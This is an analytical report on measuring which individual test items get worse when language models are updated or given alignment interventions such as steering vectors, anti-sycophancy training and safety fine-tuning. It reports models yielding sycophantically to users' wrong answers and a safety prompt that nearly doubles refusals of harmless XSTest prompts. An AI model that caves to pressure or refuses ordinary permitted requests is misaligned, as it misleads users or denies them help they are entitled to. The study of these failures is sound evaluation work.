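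For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the standard errors were 0.058 and 0.062, which give an S_diff of 0.085 and a threshold of 0.167. A pass rate over ten runs moves in steps of 0.1, so an item had to gain or lose at least two passes to exceed the threshold. The threshold for a pair of Qwen models was 0.107, which also required a change of at least two passes.

Two passes is too few for many items. The method gives every item the same threshold, but the noise depends on the item's pass probability. For an unchanged item with pass probability p and K runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is

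√(2p(1 − p) ÷ K).

At p = 0.5 with ten runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is about 0.22, so a change needs to reach about 0.44, or two standard errors, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Pass probability of an unchanged item | Standard error, ten runs each | Change needed | Chance of a two-pass change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 50% |
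| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.09 | under 1% |

The pooled threshold would therefore flag about half of the unchanged items that have a near-even chance of being answered correctly. The threshold was so low because most items hardly varied. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 items wrong in all ten runs and 524 right in all ten. These items showed no noise, which lowered the average that Cacioli applied to the items that did vary.

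Psychologists have a milder form of the same problem, and some of their software allows for it. The *RCI* function in the statistics package mirt, for example, can use a standard error that depends on the person's score. Cacioli tried separate thresholds for items of different difficulty, found even more changes that counted as reliable, and concluded that the pooled threshold was conservative. The extra changes more likely appeared because the thresholds for very easy and very hard items dropped close to zero, so that tiny changes counted. That would not make the results for items of middling difficulty any more trustworthy.

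### Testing each item separately

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested whether each item's change was larger than its run-to-run noise. It ran every item 50 times on each model and applied Fisher's exact test to the pass and fail counts. In the opening example, the model passed nine of ten runs before the intervention and six of ten after. If the intervention made no difference, those 15 passes would be split at random between the two sets of ten runs, and about 30% of the possible splits are at least as uneven as nine and six. The p-value is therefore 0.30, which is weak evidence of a decline. If the model had passed 45 of 50 runs and then 30 of 50, the pass rates would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.001.

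Cacioli recommends at least three runs per item, because three were enough for a reliability of 0.9. That reliability measures how well the runs separate easy items from hard ones across the whole benchmark. For a single item, even a fall from three passes out of three to none has a p-value of 0.10 in this test, which is weak evidence that the item got worse.

Because false alarms add up over many items, Xu and Wu controlled the false discovery rate, which *fdrSAFE* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of flagged cases in which there was no real effect. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

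1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/1,000, the next with 0.05 × 2/1,000, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that falls below its limit, and flag that item and all those before it.

If the procedure flags 60 of 1,000 items, the effective cut-off is 0.05 × 60/1,000 = 0.003, and we should expect at most about three of the 60 to be false alarms.

Xu and Wu also required the pass rate to move by at least 0.2, so that trivial changes would not count. They called an item "practically equivalent" if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, and "inconclusive" if it fitted none of the other categories. The Reliable Change Index puts both groups under "no reliable change".

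Lowering the 0.2 minimum to 0.1 never raised the share of changed items by more than two percentage points, because few changes between 0.1 and 0.2 were significant with 50 runs. The minimum could matter more in a safety test. If a model refused a dangerous request in all 50 runs before an update and in 45 after it, the item would count as practically equivalent under the usual confidence interval formula, even though the model now complies one time in ten.

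*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends a stricter rule for comparing models, declaring a difference only when their intervals don't overlap. For a single item with a pass rate near 0.5 and ten runs per condition, the rate would have to change by about 0.62 instead of 0.44, so the rule would miss more real declines.

### How many runs does one item need?

To detect a fall from pass probability p to q with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing it), the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

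n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)².

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power. For a fall from 0.5 to 0.3, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90 runs before and 90 after. The last column below uses the stricter cut-off of 0.003 from the earlier example, in which the evaluator tested 1,000 items and flagged 60.

| Fall in pass probability | Runs per condition, one item | Runs per condition, after correction |
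|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 30 | 55 |
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 60 | 110 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 90 | 170 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 385 | 710 |
| 0.99 to 0.97 | 770 | 1,400 |

The last row matters most for safety. If a model's rate of unsafe replies to a prompt rises from 1% to 3%, the risk has tripled, but detecting the change on that prompt alone takes hundreds of runs. Even 90 runs per item in each of two conditions comes to 180,000 runs for 1,000 items.

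Evaluators can concentrate those runs where estimates are uncertain. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software that does this and stops testing where an estimate is precise enough. In trials with about 200 items and up to ten runs per item, it would have avoided 59% to 84% of the runs on pass-or-fail tests. The average score changed by only about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That saving applies to the overall score. An item with a success rate near 50% still needs its 90 runs, and stopping early on stable items only frees some of the budget for them. The software also has a safeguard for success rates below 1%, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success appears. An evaluator looking for rare failures would need to reverse the scoring so that an unsafe reply counts as a "success".

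A model's confidence may also help show where extra runs would be useful. Sheng and Lu examined six updates, including the two that Cacioli studied, using a single run per version at temperature zero. For Cacioli's two pairs, the old model was less confident on a lost multiple-choice item than on a retained one more than 80% of the time. The pattern was much weaker for programming problems, where the old model's confidence in its answer was sometimes no better than chance at identifying the losses.

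### Estimating the whole distribution of changes

The number of items that show a significant decline will usually be smaller than the number that got worse, for the reason McAleavey gave about patients. If we only want to know how many items got worse, not which ones, we can learn more by analysing all the items together. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace this idea to the 1960s, when Frederic Lord tried to use short psychological tests to work out how ability varied across a population.

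Vinayak, Kong and Kakade (2019), in *Optimal Estimation of Change in a Population of Parameters*, extended it to before-and-after data. Their example is a flu vaccination policy, with five years of records per person on each side of it. That is too little to measure one person's risk, but enough to learn something about the population. Applied to a language model, the method works like this:

1. Count how many items show each combination of results, such as nine passes before and six after.
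2. Set up a grid of possible pairs of pass probabilities, and find the weights on those pairs that make the observed counts most likely.
3. Add up the weights on all pairs where the second probability is lower. The total is the estimated share of items that got worse.

The method has to compare each item's pass probability before and after the intervention, because comparing only the overall distributions can miss the change completely. Suppose half of the items start at 0.25 and half at 0.75, and an intervention swaps the two groups' probabilities. The distribution is the same, but every item has moved by 0.5.

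Raw changes in pass rates also look larger than the true ones. On average,

(observed change)² = (true change)² + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ K,

where p and q are the item's true pass probabilities. If nothing has changed and every item has p = 0.5, ten runs per condition give an average of 0.05, as if a typical item had moved by 0.22. Vinayak and colleagues give a correction that needs only two runs per condition. For X passes before and Y after, the average over items of

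X(X − 1) ÷ K(K − 1) + Y(Y − 1) ÷ K(K − 1) − 2XY ÷ K²

is an unbiased estimate of the average squared true change. It shows how much the items moved, but not in which direction.

The fitted distribution can also give the probability that a particular item got worse. Suppose 90% of items stayed at a pass probability of 0.75 and the other 10% fell from 0.9 to 0.6. An item that passed nine times out of 10 before and six out of 10 after then has a 28% chance of having fallen. If half of all items had fallen, the chance would be 78%. For an item that passed 45 times out of 50 before and 30 out of 50 after, the chance is 98% even if only 10% of items fell, because with that many attempts the item's own record outweighs what happened to the others.

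*Empirical Bayes Shrinkage of Functional Effects* (2026), a genetics paper, defines two measures that an evaluator could apply to a list of suspect items. The local false discovery rate is the probability that an item has not changed, which is 72% in the first case above. Its average over the list estimates the share of false alarms. The local false sign rate is the probability of getting the direction of an item's change wrong. It is probably the better choice for language models, since most interventions will shift nearly every pass probability at least slightly.

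An evaluator can estimate how many items got worse without knowing which ones did. If 100 items each have a 28% chance of having got worse, about 28 of them did.

The estimate depends on the statistical model used. The grid method makes few assumptions, but several distributions may fit the same data equally well, and the simulations by Vinayak and colleagues used a million items. With 1,000 items, many evaluators would choose a smoother curve with fewer quantities to estimate, but that curve can have the wrong shape. When the UK AI Security Institute analysed results from GAIA, a test for AI agents, it found that success rates clustered at two levels, which a curve with a single peak would have described poorly. Some statistical models rule out in advance that an improved AI model gets worse on any item. Xu and Wu describe a study that gave each of 18 GPT models a single ability score, which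 forces success rates on all items to move in the same direction between two versions.

### The permutation null

An evaluator can check any of these rules by shuffling the data so that "before" and "after" no longer mean anything, then counting how many items the rule still flags. Xu and Wu did this in four steps:

1. Put an item's 100 results, 50 from each model, into one pile.
2. Deal them at random into two sets of 50.
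3. Do the same for every item and rerun the whole classification.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and note the level that the number of flagged items exceeded in only 5% of the shuffles.

That level was zero for every combination of upgrade and benchmark. Xu and Wu overstate this result when they conclude that every change they reported lies above the noise floor. When nothing has changed anywhere, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should flag something in at most one shuffle out of 20, so we would expect a level of zero. The real data contained many changes, which loosens the cut-off and lets some false alarms through. With the false discovery rate held at 5%, up to about 23 of the 457 reported changes could be false.

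The shuffle has to mix individual runs. If an evaluator keeps each item's old runs together and its new runs together, and swaps only the two labels, each item's change stays the same size and only its direction varies. That tests whether improvements outnumber declines, not whether either is larger than noise. Cacioli used "block-level" permutations, which appear from the published numbers to have worked this way.

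### Two updates of small models

The studies by Cacioli and by Xu and Wu both compared successive versions of a model on capability tests, so their deterioration rates measure how ordinary updates change right and wrong answers. Neither study tested an alignment intervention, so the rates don't show how safety training affects refusals or sycophancy.

Cacioli used 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3 8B. By the Reliable Change Index, 11.0% of items improved and 10.3% deteriorated in the Llama update, while 15.3% improved and 12.7% deteriorated in the Qwen update.

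The paper gives two different totals for the Llama items that changed. The percentages above come to 426 of 2,000 items, and the paper uses the same number when it discusses the size of the changes. Elsewhere it reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591. By that count, 13.5% of the items deteriorated instead of 10.3%. The Qwen totals are consistent, with 306 improvements and 254 deteriorations in both places.

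Qwen had 254 deteriorations, below 299, the 95th percentile of the permutation null. Cacioli takes this to mean that shuffled labels could have produced them. But if the shuffle could only reverse the direction of each change, about half of the 560 changed items would get worse in a typical shuffle, and the 95th percentile would be about 299. A count below 299 would then show only that declines did not clearly outnumber improvements.

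The Llama deteriorations exceeded their null cut-off, 270 to 229, but this seems to result from the conflicting totals. We would expect a cut-off of about 229 for 426 changed items, but the 270 deteriorations belong to the total of 591. For 591 items the cut-off would be about 316, which is more than 270.

The size of the changes is better evidence that many of them were real. In the Qwen update, about 472 of the 560 flagged items moved by at least four passes out of ten. An item whose underlying pass rate stayed the same would move that much at most 12% of the time, so noise could explain no more than about 75 such changes among the 652 items that were not stuck at the same extreme in both versions. Only 88 of the 560 changes were smaller, so at least 166 of the large changes must have been declines. Noise would account for fewer than 40 of those declines, which leaves roughly 130 items,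 or 6% of the benchmark, that got worse while the average rose.

Whether an item improved or deteriorated depended heavily on its initial pass rate. Among Llama items that started between 0 and 0.2, 163 of 454 reliably improved and none deteriorated. Among those that started between 0.8 and 1.0, 105 of 187 deteriorated and none improved. Regression to the mean explains part of this pattern, but the choice of items also exaggerates it. Cacioli left out items that both versions always got wrong or always got right, so an item that Llama 3 failed ten times out of ten stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 passed it at least once.

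The results by subject are harder to explain as noise. With Llama 3.1, more items improved than deteriorated in economics, law and psychology, but in physics only about two improved for every three that deteriorated. With Qwen 3, more items improved than deteriorated in physics, but in law only about four improved for every five that deteriorated. Cacioli points out that regression to the mean should affect all subjects in the same way, so the reversals probably reflect something about each model. The differences between subjects were statistically significant but fairly small. The changes from the two updates were also only weakly correlated (0.11 across the 431 items Cacioli could compare), so knowing which items one update damaged would be little help in predicting which items the next would damage.

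### Three upgrades between GPT models

Xu and Wu studied much stronger models and ran each item five times as often. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026 they gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They compared each model with each later one.

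| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
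| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

In the six cases where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. In the three where it fell, between 6.7% and 10.7% got reliably better. These figures are firmer than Cacioli's because they come from judging every item against its own noise and correcting for the number of tests. They probably understate the number of items that got worse, since up to a quarter were inconclusive. Some percentages also rest on very few items, such as the 6.0% for Omni-MATH, which is six problems.

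Problems that got worse in one upgrade did not always stay worse. On Omni-MATH, 15% of problems got worse between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but only 5% were worse in Sol than in GPT-5.4. Some of the problems that got worse in Sol were ones that GPT-5.5 had improved on relative to GPT-5.4, so a company that upgraded directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol would not have seen those losses.

The count also depends on how strictly the evaluator marks the answers. IFBench has a strict score and a loose score that ignores a fixed set of surface formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict average fell by 3.9 points and the loose average by only 0.04. Format failures rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000 replies, which accounts for nearly all of the strict decline. These are real failures for a company whose software parses the replies, though a person reading them might not mind. Xu and Wu report the loose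 result only as an average, so we can't tell how many of the 13.3% of prompts that got worse would still count as worse under the loose score.

The rates don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers chose tests on which the models had room to change. A benchmark on which the models nearly always succeed would have shown fewer changes in either direction. The researchers screened eleven benchmarks with 30 items each and counted the items on which at least one model passed between 10% and 90% of the time. Omni-MATH had 21 such items. MMLU-Pro, which Cacioli used, had only two and didn't qualify. The researchers left the screening runs out of the final analysis, so regression to the mean should not have biased the results.

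### What a single run would have found

Xu and Wu also drew one of the 50 runs at random for each item and model, to see what an ordinary evaluation would have reported. This gave 175 negative flips over the nine comparisons. Of these, 87 were reliable regressions according to the full 50 runs. Another 54 were inconclusive, 26 were on items that had hardly changed, and eight were on items that had reliably improved.

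The single runs also missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions in the full data. They gave the same result for both models on 105 of these items and showed an apparent improvement on ten. The total number of flips, 175, was not far from 202, but this was partly luck, because false alarms offset most of the missed cases.

Cacioli made a similar comparison for the Llama update, using one run per version at temperature zero. Of the 425 items that had reliably changed, 179 (42%) did not flip. Of the 329 items that flipped, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. This 25% is a share of the flipped items, although the paper's abstract and Xu and Wu describe it as the share of unchanged items that were falsely flagged. That share is only about 5%. These percentages depend on the pooled threshold, so some of the 425 changes may be noise.

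Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5, then Sol, finishing each model before starting the next, and never reran an earlier one. Fifty runs would not protect against an unannounced change to the serving software between two of these phases, and shuffling the labels would not reveal it.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* shows why a later rerun is useful. It reports two gaps between versions of a model, only one of which held up when the tests were repeated about a day later. Xu and Wu have released all their responses with timestamps, so anyone can compare a model's earlier and later runs to see whether it changed during testing. But only a rerun of GPT-5.4 in mid-August could have shown how many of its items would appear to get worse in a fortnight without an upgrade.

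## Which alignment interventions make some cases worse?

An ordinary update changes a model in many ways at once. An alignment intervention usually has a narrower aim, such as stopping the model from giving in to users, so it is easier to say what counts as getting worse. Researchers have found that steering vectors, training and prompts against sycophancy, safety prompts, and safety fine-tuning have all made some cases worse. Some of these effects are far too large to be noise, while others involve only one or two questions.

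### How a steering vector works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which developers add to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested a common way of making one:

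1. Take a question with two possible answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the target behaviour.
2. Give the model the question followed by the target answer, and record the activations of one layer at that answer. Do the same with the other answer.
3. Subtract the second list from the first. The average of these differences over all the training questions is the steering vector.
4. When the model answers a new question, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations of the same layer.

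To see whether a vector worked, Tan and colleagues used the logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and

logit difference = logit of the target answer − logit of the other answer.

If the logit difference is m and we ignore every other token, the target answer has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−m). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. If steering lowers the difference, it has made the target answer less likely, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

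Researchers can read the logits directly instead of sampling answers. The logits differ between runs only by small rounding differences, so each question needs just one measurement with the steering vector and one without. But such a precise measure also picks up trivial changes. In these invented cases, steering moves the first three questions the wrong way and the fourth the right way.

| Logit difference, before and after | Probability of the target answer | Does the likelier answer change? |
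|---|---|---|
| 3.00 to 2.90 | 95.3% to 94.8% | No |
| 0.05 to −0.05 | 51.2% to 48.8% | Yes |
| 3.00 to −1.00 | 95.3% to 26.9% | Yes |
| −3.00 to −1.00 | 4.7% to 26.9% | No |

A count of questions that moved the wrong way gives the first and third rows the same weight.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Earlier studies of steering had mostly looked at average effects, but Tan and colleagues measured the effect on individual questions. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of questions, each covering one behaviour, such as willingness to accept a change of goals. For each test question, they applied the steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the resulting logit differences. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question. The slopes varied widely within every behaviour,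 and for several behaviours almost half of them were negative.

We would also expect a vector unrelated to the behaviour to steer half of the questions the wrong way. Tan and colleagues assigned the labels A and B to the answers at random, so a vector that simply pushed the model towards A would have this effect. The models were in fact easier to steer towards A for some behaviours and towards B for others. In the sets with yes-or-no answers, it also mattered whether the target answer was yes or no. These preferences explained a large part of the variation between questions in some sets, even though the training questions had used each label equally often. Some of the wrong-way steering may therefore come from the multiple-choice format and disappear in ordinary conversation, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

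In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these behaviours and tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven raised the average logit difference, but 29% to 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt style. This share varied more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, some of the vectors also lowered the average, so an evaluator could have spotted the problem from the average alone.

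Noise is unlikely to explain these results. The researchers didn't sample answers, and vectors they made from different random sets of 200 or more training questions were almost identical. But they counted every fall in the logit difference, however small, so the 29% to 43% doesn't show how many answers changed. A minimum size, like the 0.2 change in pass rate that Xu and Wu required, would make the figure more useful. The evidence also comes from one small model released in 2023, and Braun and colleagues recommend testing other models and questions without fixed options.

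### Warning signs in the training data

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same 36 behaviours, looks for properties of the training data that predict unreliable steering. Each training question gives one difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The average represents them well if they all point in much the same direction, but otherwise it may represent none of them. For instance, (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which points in a very different direction from either.

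Braun measured the agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Behaviours with higher agreement had fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for target answers and for other answers formed two clearly separate groups along the direction of the vector. Braun measured this separation by dividing the distance between the two group averages by the typical spread within the groups.

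Before using a vector, developers can calculate both measures to predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, but not which questions will get worse. Braun's explanation is that many behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model's activations, so adding the same vector every time is too crude.

Another approach is to set the vector's strength for each prompt according to how closely the concept in the prompt matches the vector, as Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) do in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*. They report that the method improved the logit difference on over 77% of prompts, which leaves up to 23% that it didn't improve. The method also compares the logit differences at several strengths. If it does this on the test prompts, the logit difference is used both to choose the strength and to evaluate the result, which would make the method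 look better than it is.

### Training against sycophancy

Some of the largest losses come from training models to resist pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested four open-weight models on four sets of questions. After answering, the model received a second message. In the pressure condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the evidence condition, the message contained a reference note that supported the correct answer, presented either neutrally or as the user's own opinion.

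The yielding rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model gives up under pressure. The updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after seeing the evidence. A good model would have a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Before any training, the average yielding rate was 70.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.1% for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to keep correct answers under pressure. This method shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The table gives the changes in percentage points on questions not used in training. The first updating figure is for the neutral note and the second is for the user's opinion.

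| Questions | Llama 3.1: yielding | Llama 3.1: updating | Qwen3: yielding | Qwen3: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1, −3.0 | +12.6 | +12.6, +11.3 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | −41.9 | +9.6, +11.3 | +17.4 | +2.3, +5.7 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | −32.9 | −53.7, −48.9 | +4.5 | −6.3, −4.9 |
| AQuA (mathematical problems) | −25.9 | −18.3, −53.2 | +9.9 | −1.7, +2.3 |

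On true-or-false claims, Llama 3.1's yielding rate fell by 32.9 points after training, which would count as a clear success on a test of sycophancy alone. But the model also became much worse at correcting its mistakes. When the user offered the evidence as an opinion, the updating rate fell by 48.9 points. It had been about 56% on a similar set of claims before training, so the model would probably now correct itself less than 10% of the time when users offer good evidence this way.

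In numbers of claims, the gain and the loss were about the same size. Llama 3.1 initially got about 63% of such claims right. Out of 1,000 test claims, it therefore gave up roughly 200 fewer correct answers under pressure, and corrected roughly 200 fewer wrong ones when it saw the neutral note. (This ignores a fall of seven points in the accuracy of its first answers.)

The loss was avoidable in this case. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 to hold firm under pressure and to accept evidence, its yielding rate on the true-or-false claims fell by 26.4 points and both updating rates rose. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, at least one of the three rates still got worse after joint training.

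Training Qwen3 against yielding made it yield more on all four sets. The training method may be the cause. When the researchers instead used ordinary fine-tuning on the better replies alone, Qwen3's yielding fell on three of the four sets, though by only 0.3 points on one of them, and rose by 10.8 points on the fourth, the mathematical problems.

The falls of around 50 points on the true-or-false claims are far larger than noise. With about 370 wrong answers to correct, chance would typically shift the difference between two updating rates by about three points. Qwen3's rise of 17.4 points on PopQA is also well outside that range. The TruthfulQA results are much weaker evidence, because the test set has only 120 questions. Qwen3's rise of 12.6 points there amounts to about six questions, and Llama 3.1's fall of 3.0 points to about two. The paper still counts Llama 3.1's fall as a case where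 training against pressure damaged updating.

The models always chose the most likely next token, so their answers had little random variation. Training also adds noise, but the paper gives one figure for each combination of model, training method and question set, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with another seed. The very large losses would probably appear again, but the smaller ones might not.

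A lower updating rate isn't always bad. The evidence in these tests always supported the correct answer, but real users also offer false or misleading evidence, and a model that updates less often would reject some of that too.

### Why do sycophancy and useful corrections fall together?

A model changes its answer in response to new input both when it gives in to pressure and when it accepts a correction. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they pruned (set to zero) 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They chose weights that contributed to sycophantic answers but mattered little for ordinary ones, without using any examples of useful corrections. As a control, they pruned 1,000 random weights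 of similar size from the same parts of each model.

Before pruning, Llama gave up 57.4% of its correct answers on new questions when the user disagreed. Pruning reduced this to 37.5%, while the sham intervention had no effect on it. Performance on most general tests barely changed. But the pruned models also accepted fewer corrections. In nearly every condition, they switched less often both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, even when the prompt described the claim's source as reliable.

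The researchers also measured how far a claim moved the log-odds of an answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between that answer's probability and the combined probability of all other answers. The table compares the kind of change they wanted to reduce with a kind that a useful model needs.

| Model and claim | Shift before pruning | Shift after pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: user asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
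| Llama: reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen: user asserts a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen: reliable source asserts the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, pruning weakened the useful response more than the harmful one. If a correct answer starts with a probability of 1%, a typical claim from a reliable source would raise it to about 82% in the original model but only to about 15% in the pruned one. In Qwen, pruning weakened the harmful response more.

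Shapira and colleagues then chose weights again, this time using only answers that models had changed because of a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. When they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, only 70% to 85% of the weights matched. This rerun control shows how much overlap to expect when the aim is unchanged.

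*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reached a similar conclusion using a different method. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons (small processing units) that mattered most for yielding were also among the 50 that mattered most for updating, depending on the model. The researchers tried to separate the two behaviours by removing the part of each steering direction that it shared with the other. This raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36, but in several of the ten, updating rose by only 1.3 points, which is a single question.

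### Prompts against sycophancy

Developers can also tell a model not to defer to users. Shapira and colleagues tried two system prompts that do this on two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, and on Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less willing to accept answers from experts, textbooks and tools. The more a prompt reduced deference to users, the more it reduced acceptance of these other sources (correlation 0.87).

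A similar pattern appeared between models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted the suggestions of reliable sources only 27% of the time, against 98%. On a test of sycophancy alone, Opus 5 would look much better. The source was right on half of the questions and wrong on the other half, and these rates average over both. To show how many useful corrections a prompt had made a model reject, an evaluator would have to report the two halves separately.

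Some measures against sycophancy made the model worse in other ways. A prompt that encouraged reflection reduced how often Llama 3.1 gave in from 57.4% to 21.8%, a larger improvement than pruning achieved. It also cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%, though part of this fall could come from a change in how the model formats its answers. A steering vector against sycophancy hardly reduced giving in, but it cut accuracy on trivia questions from 62.4% to 21.6%. It also made another type of sycophancy worse, as the model reversed its moral judgements under pressure in 66% of cases, up from 33%.

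### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training can also introduce sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. Fukui attributes this to changes in the model's training. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* also cites evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic and less reliable. Developers who want a friendlier model therefore have good reason to check whether it still disagrees with users when they are wrong.

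OpenAI's withdrawal of the update shows that a developer can release an update bad enough to reverse, but not how many conversations got worse. To count them, OpenAI would have to replay a sample of users' messages through both versions several times and compare the replies message by message.

### Safety prompts and safety fine-tuning

A safety intervention can fail by making a model start answering dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *PSYCHOSAFE*. They wanted models to refuse more supportively when a request involves suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons or violence. They tried a long system prompt on Qwen 3.5 27B, and separately fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 requests. For the replies in the training data, they reused just 14 handwritten examples.

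They tested the results on XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that really are unsafe. A question about killing a computer process, for instance, is harmless, while the same question about a person is not. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of prompts:

| Version of the model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) | Handled correctly (of 450) |
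|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 118 | 33 | 335 |
| With the system prompt | 157 | 60 | 347 |
| Fine-tuned | 34 | 9 | 275 |

With the system prompt, the model handled 12 more prompts correctly overall, but it refused at least 27 harmless prompts that it had previously answered. Unnecessary refusals nearly doubled, which the overall score alone would not show.

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 59% to 17%, so at least 84 prompts went from refused to answered. Random variation between runs would rarely produce a difference of more than about ten points, so it can't plausibly explain a drop of 42.

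The judge might explain why recorded refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 59% to 17%. Barmina and colleagues suggest instead that the fine-tuned model refuses well on the topics it was trained on and treats the XSTest prompts as outside its scope. But on SORRY-Bench, another test of unsafe requests, the original model complied with 17.1% of the requests and the fine-tuned model with none, even though many of the test's 44 risk categories are well beyond the five training topics. The two tests used different judges. The XSTest judge, a much smaller Qwen model, may not have recognised the new, supportive style of refusal, which would also explain why recorded refusals fell on harmless prompts. This is a guess, but someone could check it by reading the 84 or more replies that changed. Until then, it is unclear whether the fall, which is large and looks repeatable, is a loss of safety.

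Barmina and colleagues also had a judge score replies to 500 new requests on the five training topics. Fine-tuning raised the overall score from 71.9 to 82.7 out of 100, because the model refused more consistently and nearly always suggested a source of help. But the average relevance rating fell from 3.90 to 3.37 out of 5. The researchers read the low-rated replies and found that the model often relied on a generic crisis message and sometimes treated victims and witnesses as if they were planning to do harm. The intervention made replies worse for these people, which can't be seen from the overall score.

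### Groups of agents in different languages

The effect of a safety instruction can also depend on language. In Fukui's simulations, the instruction made groups of agents behave better in English but worse in Japanese. The study ran 1,584 simulations, repeating each condition many times, so its statistical tests account for variation between runs. The improvement in English was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001). The deterioration in Japanese was less certain (p = 0.038) and, unlike the improvement, was specific to one model.

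Fukui registered the plans for all four studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. One study tested a remedy that gave some agents instructions meant to make them conform less to the group. But conformity stayed above 84%, and the agents with the new instructions became the main source of the unhealthy behaviour.

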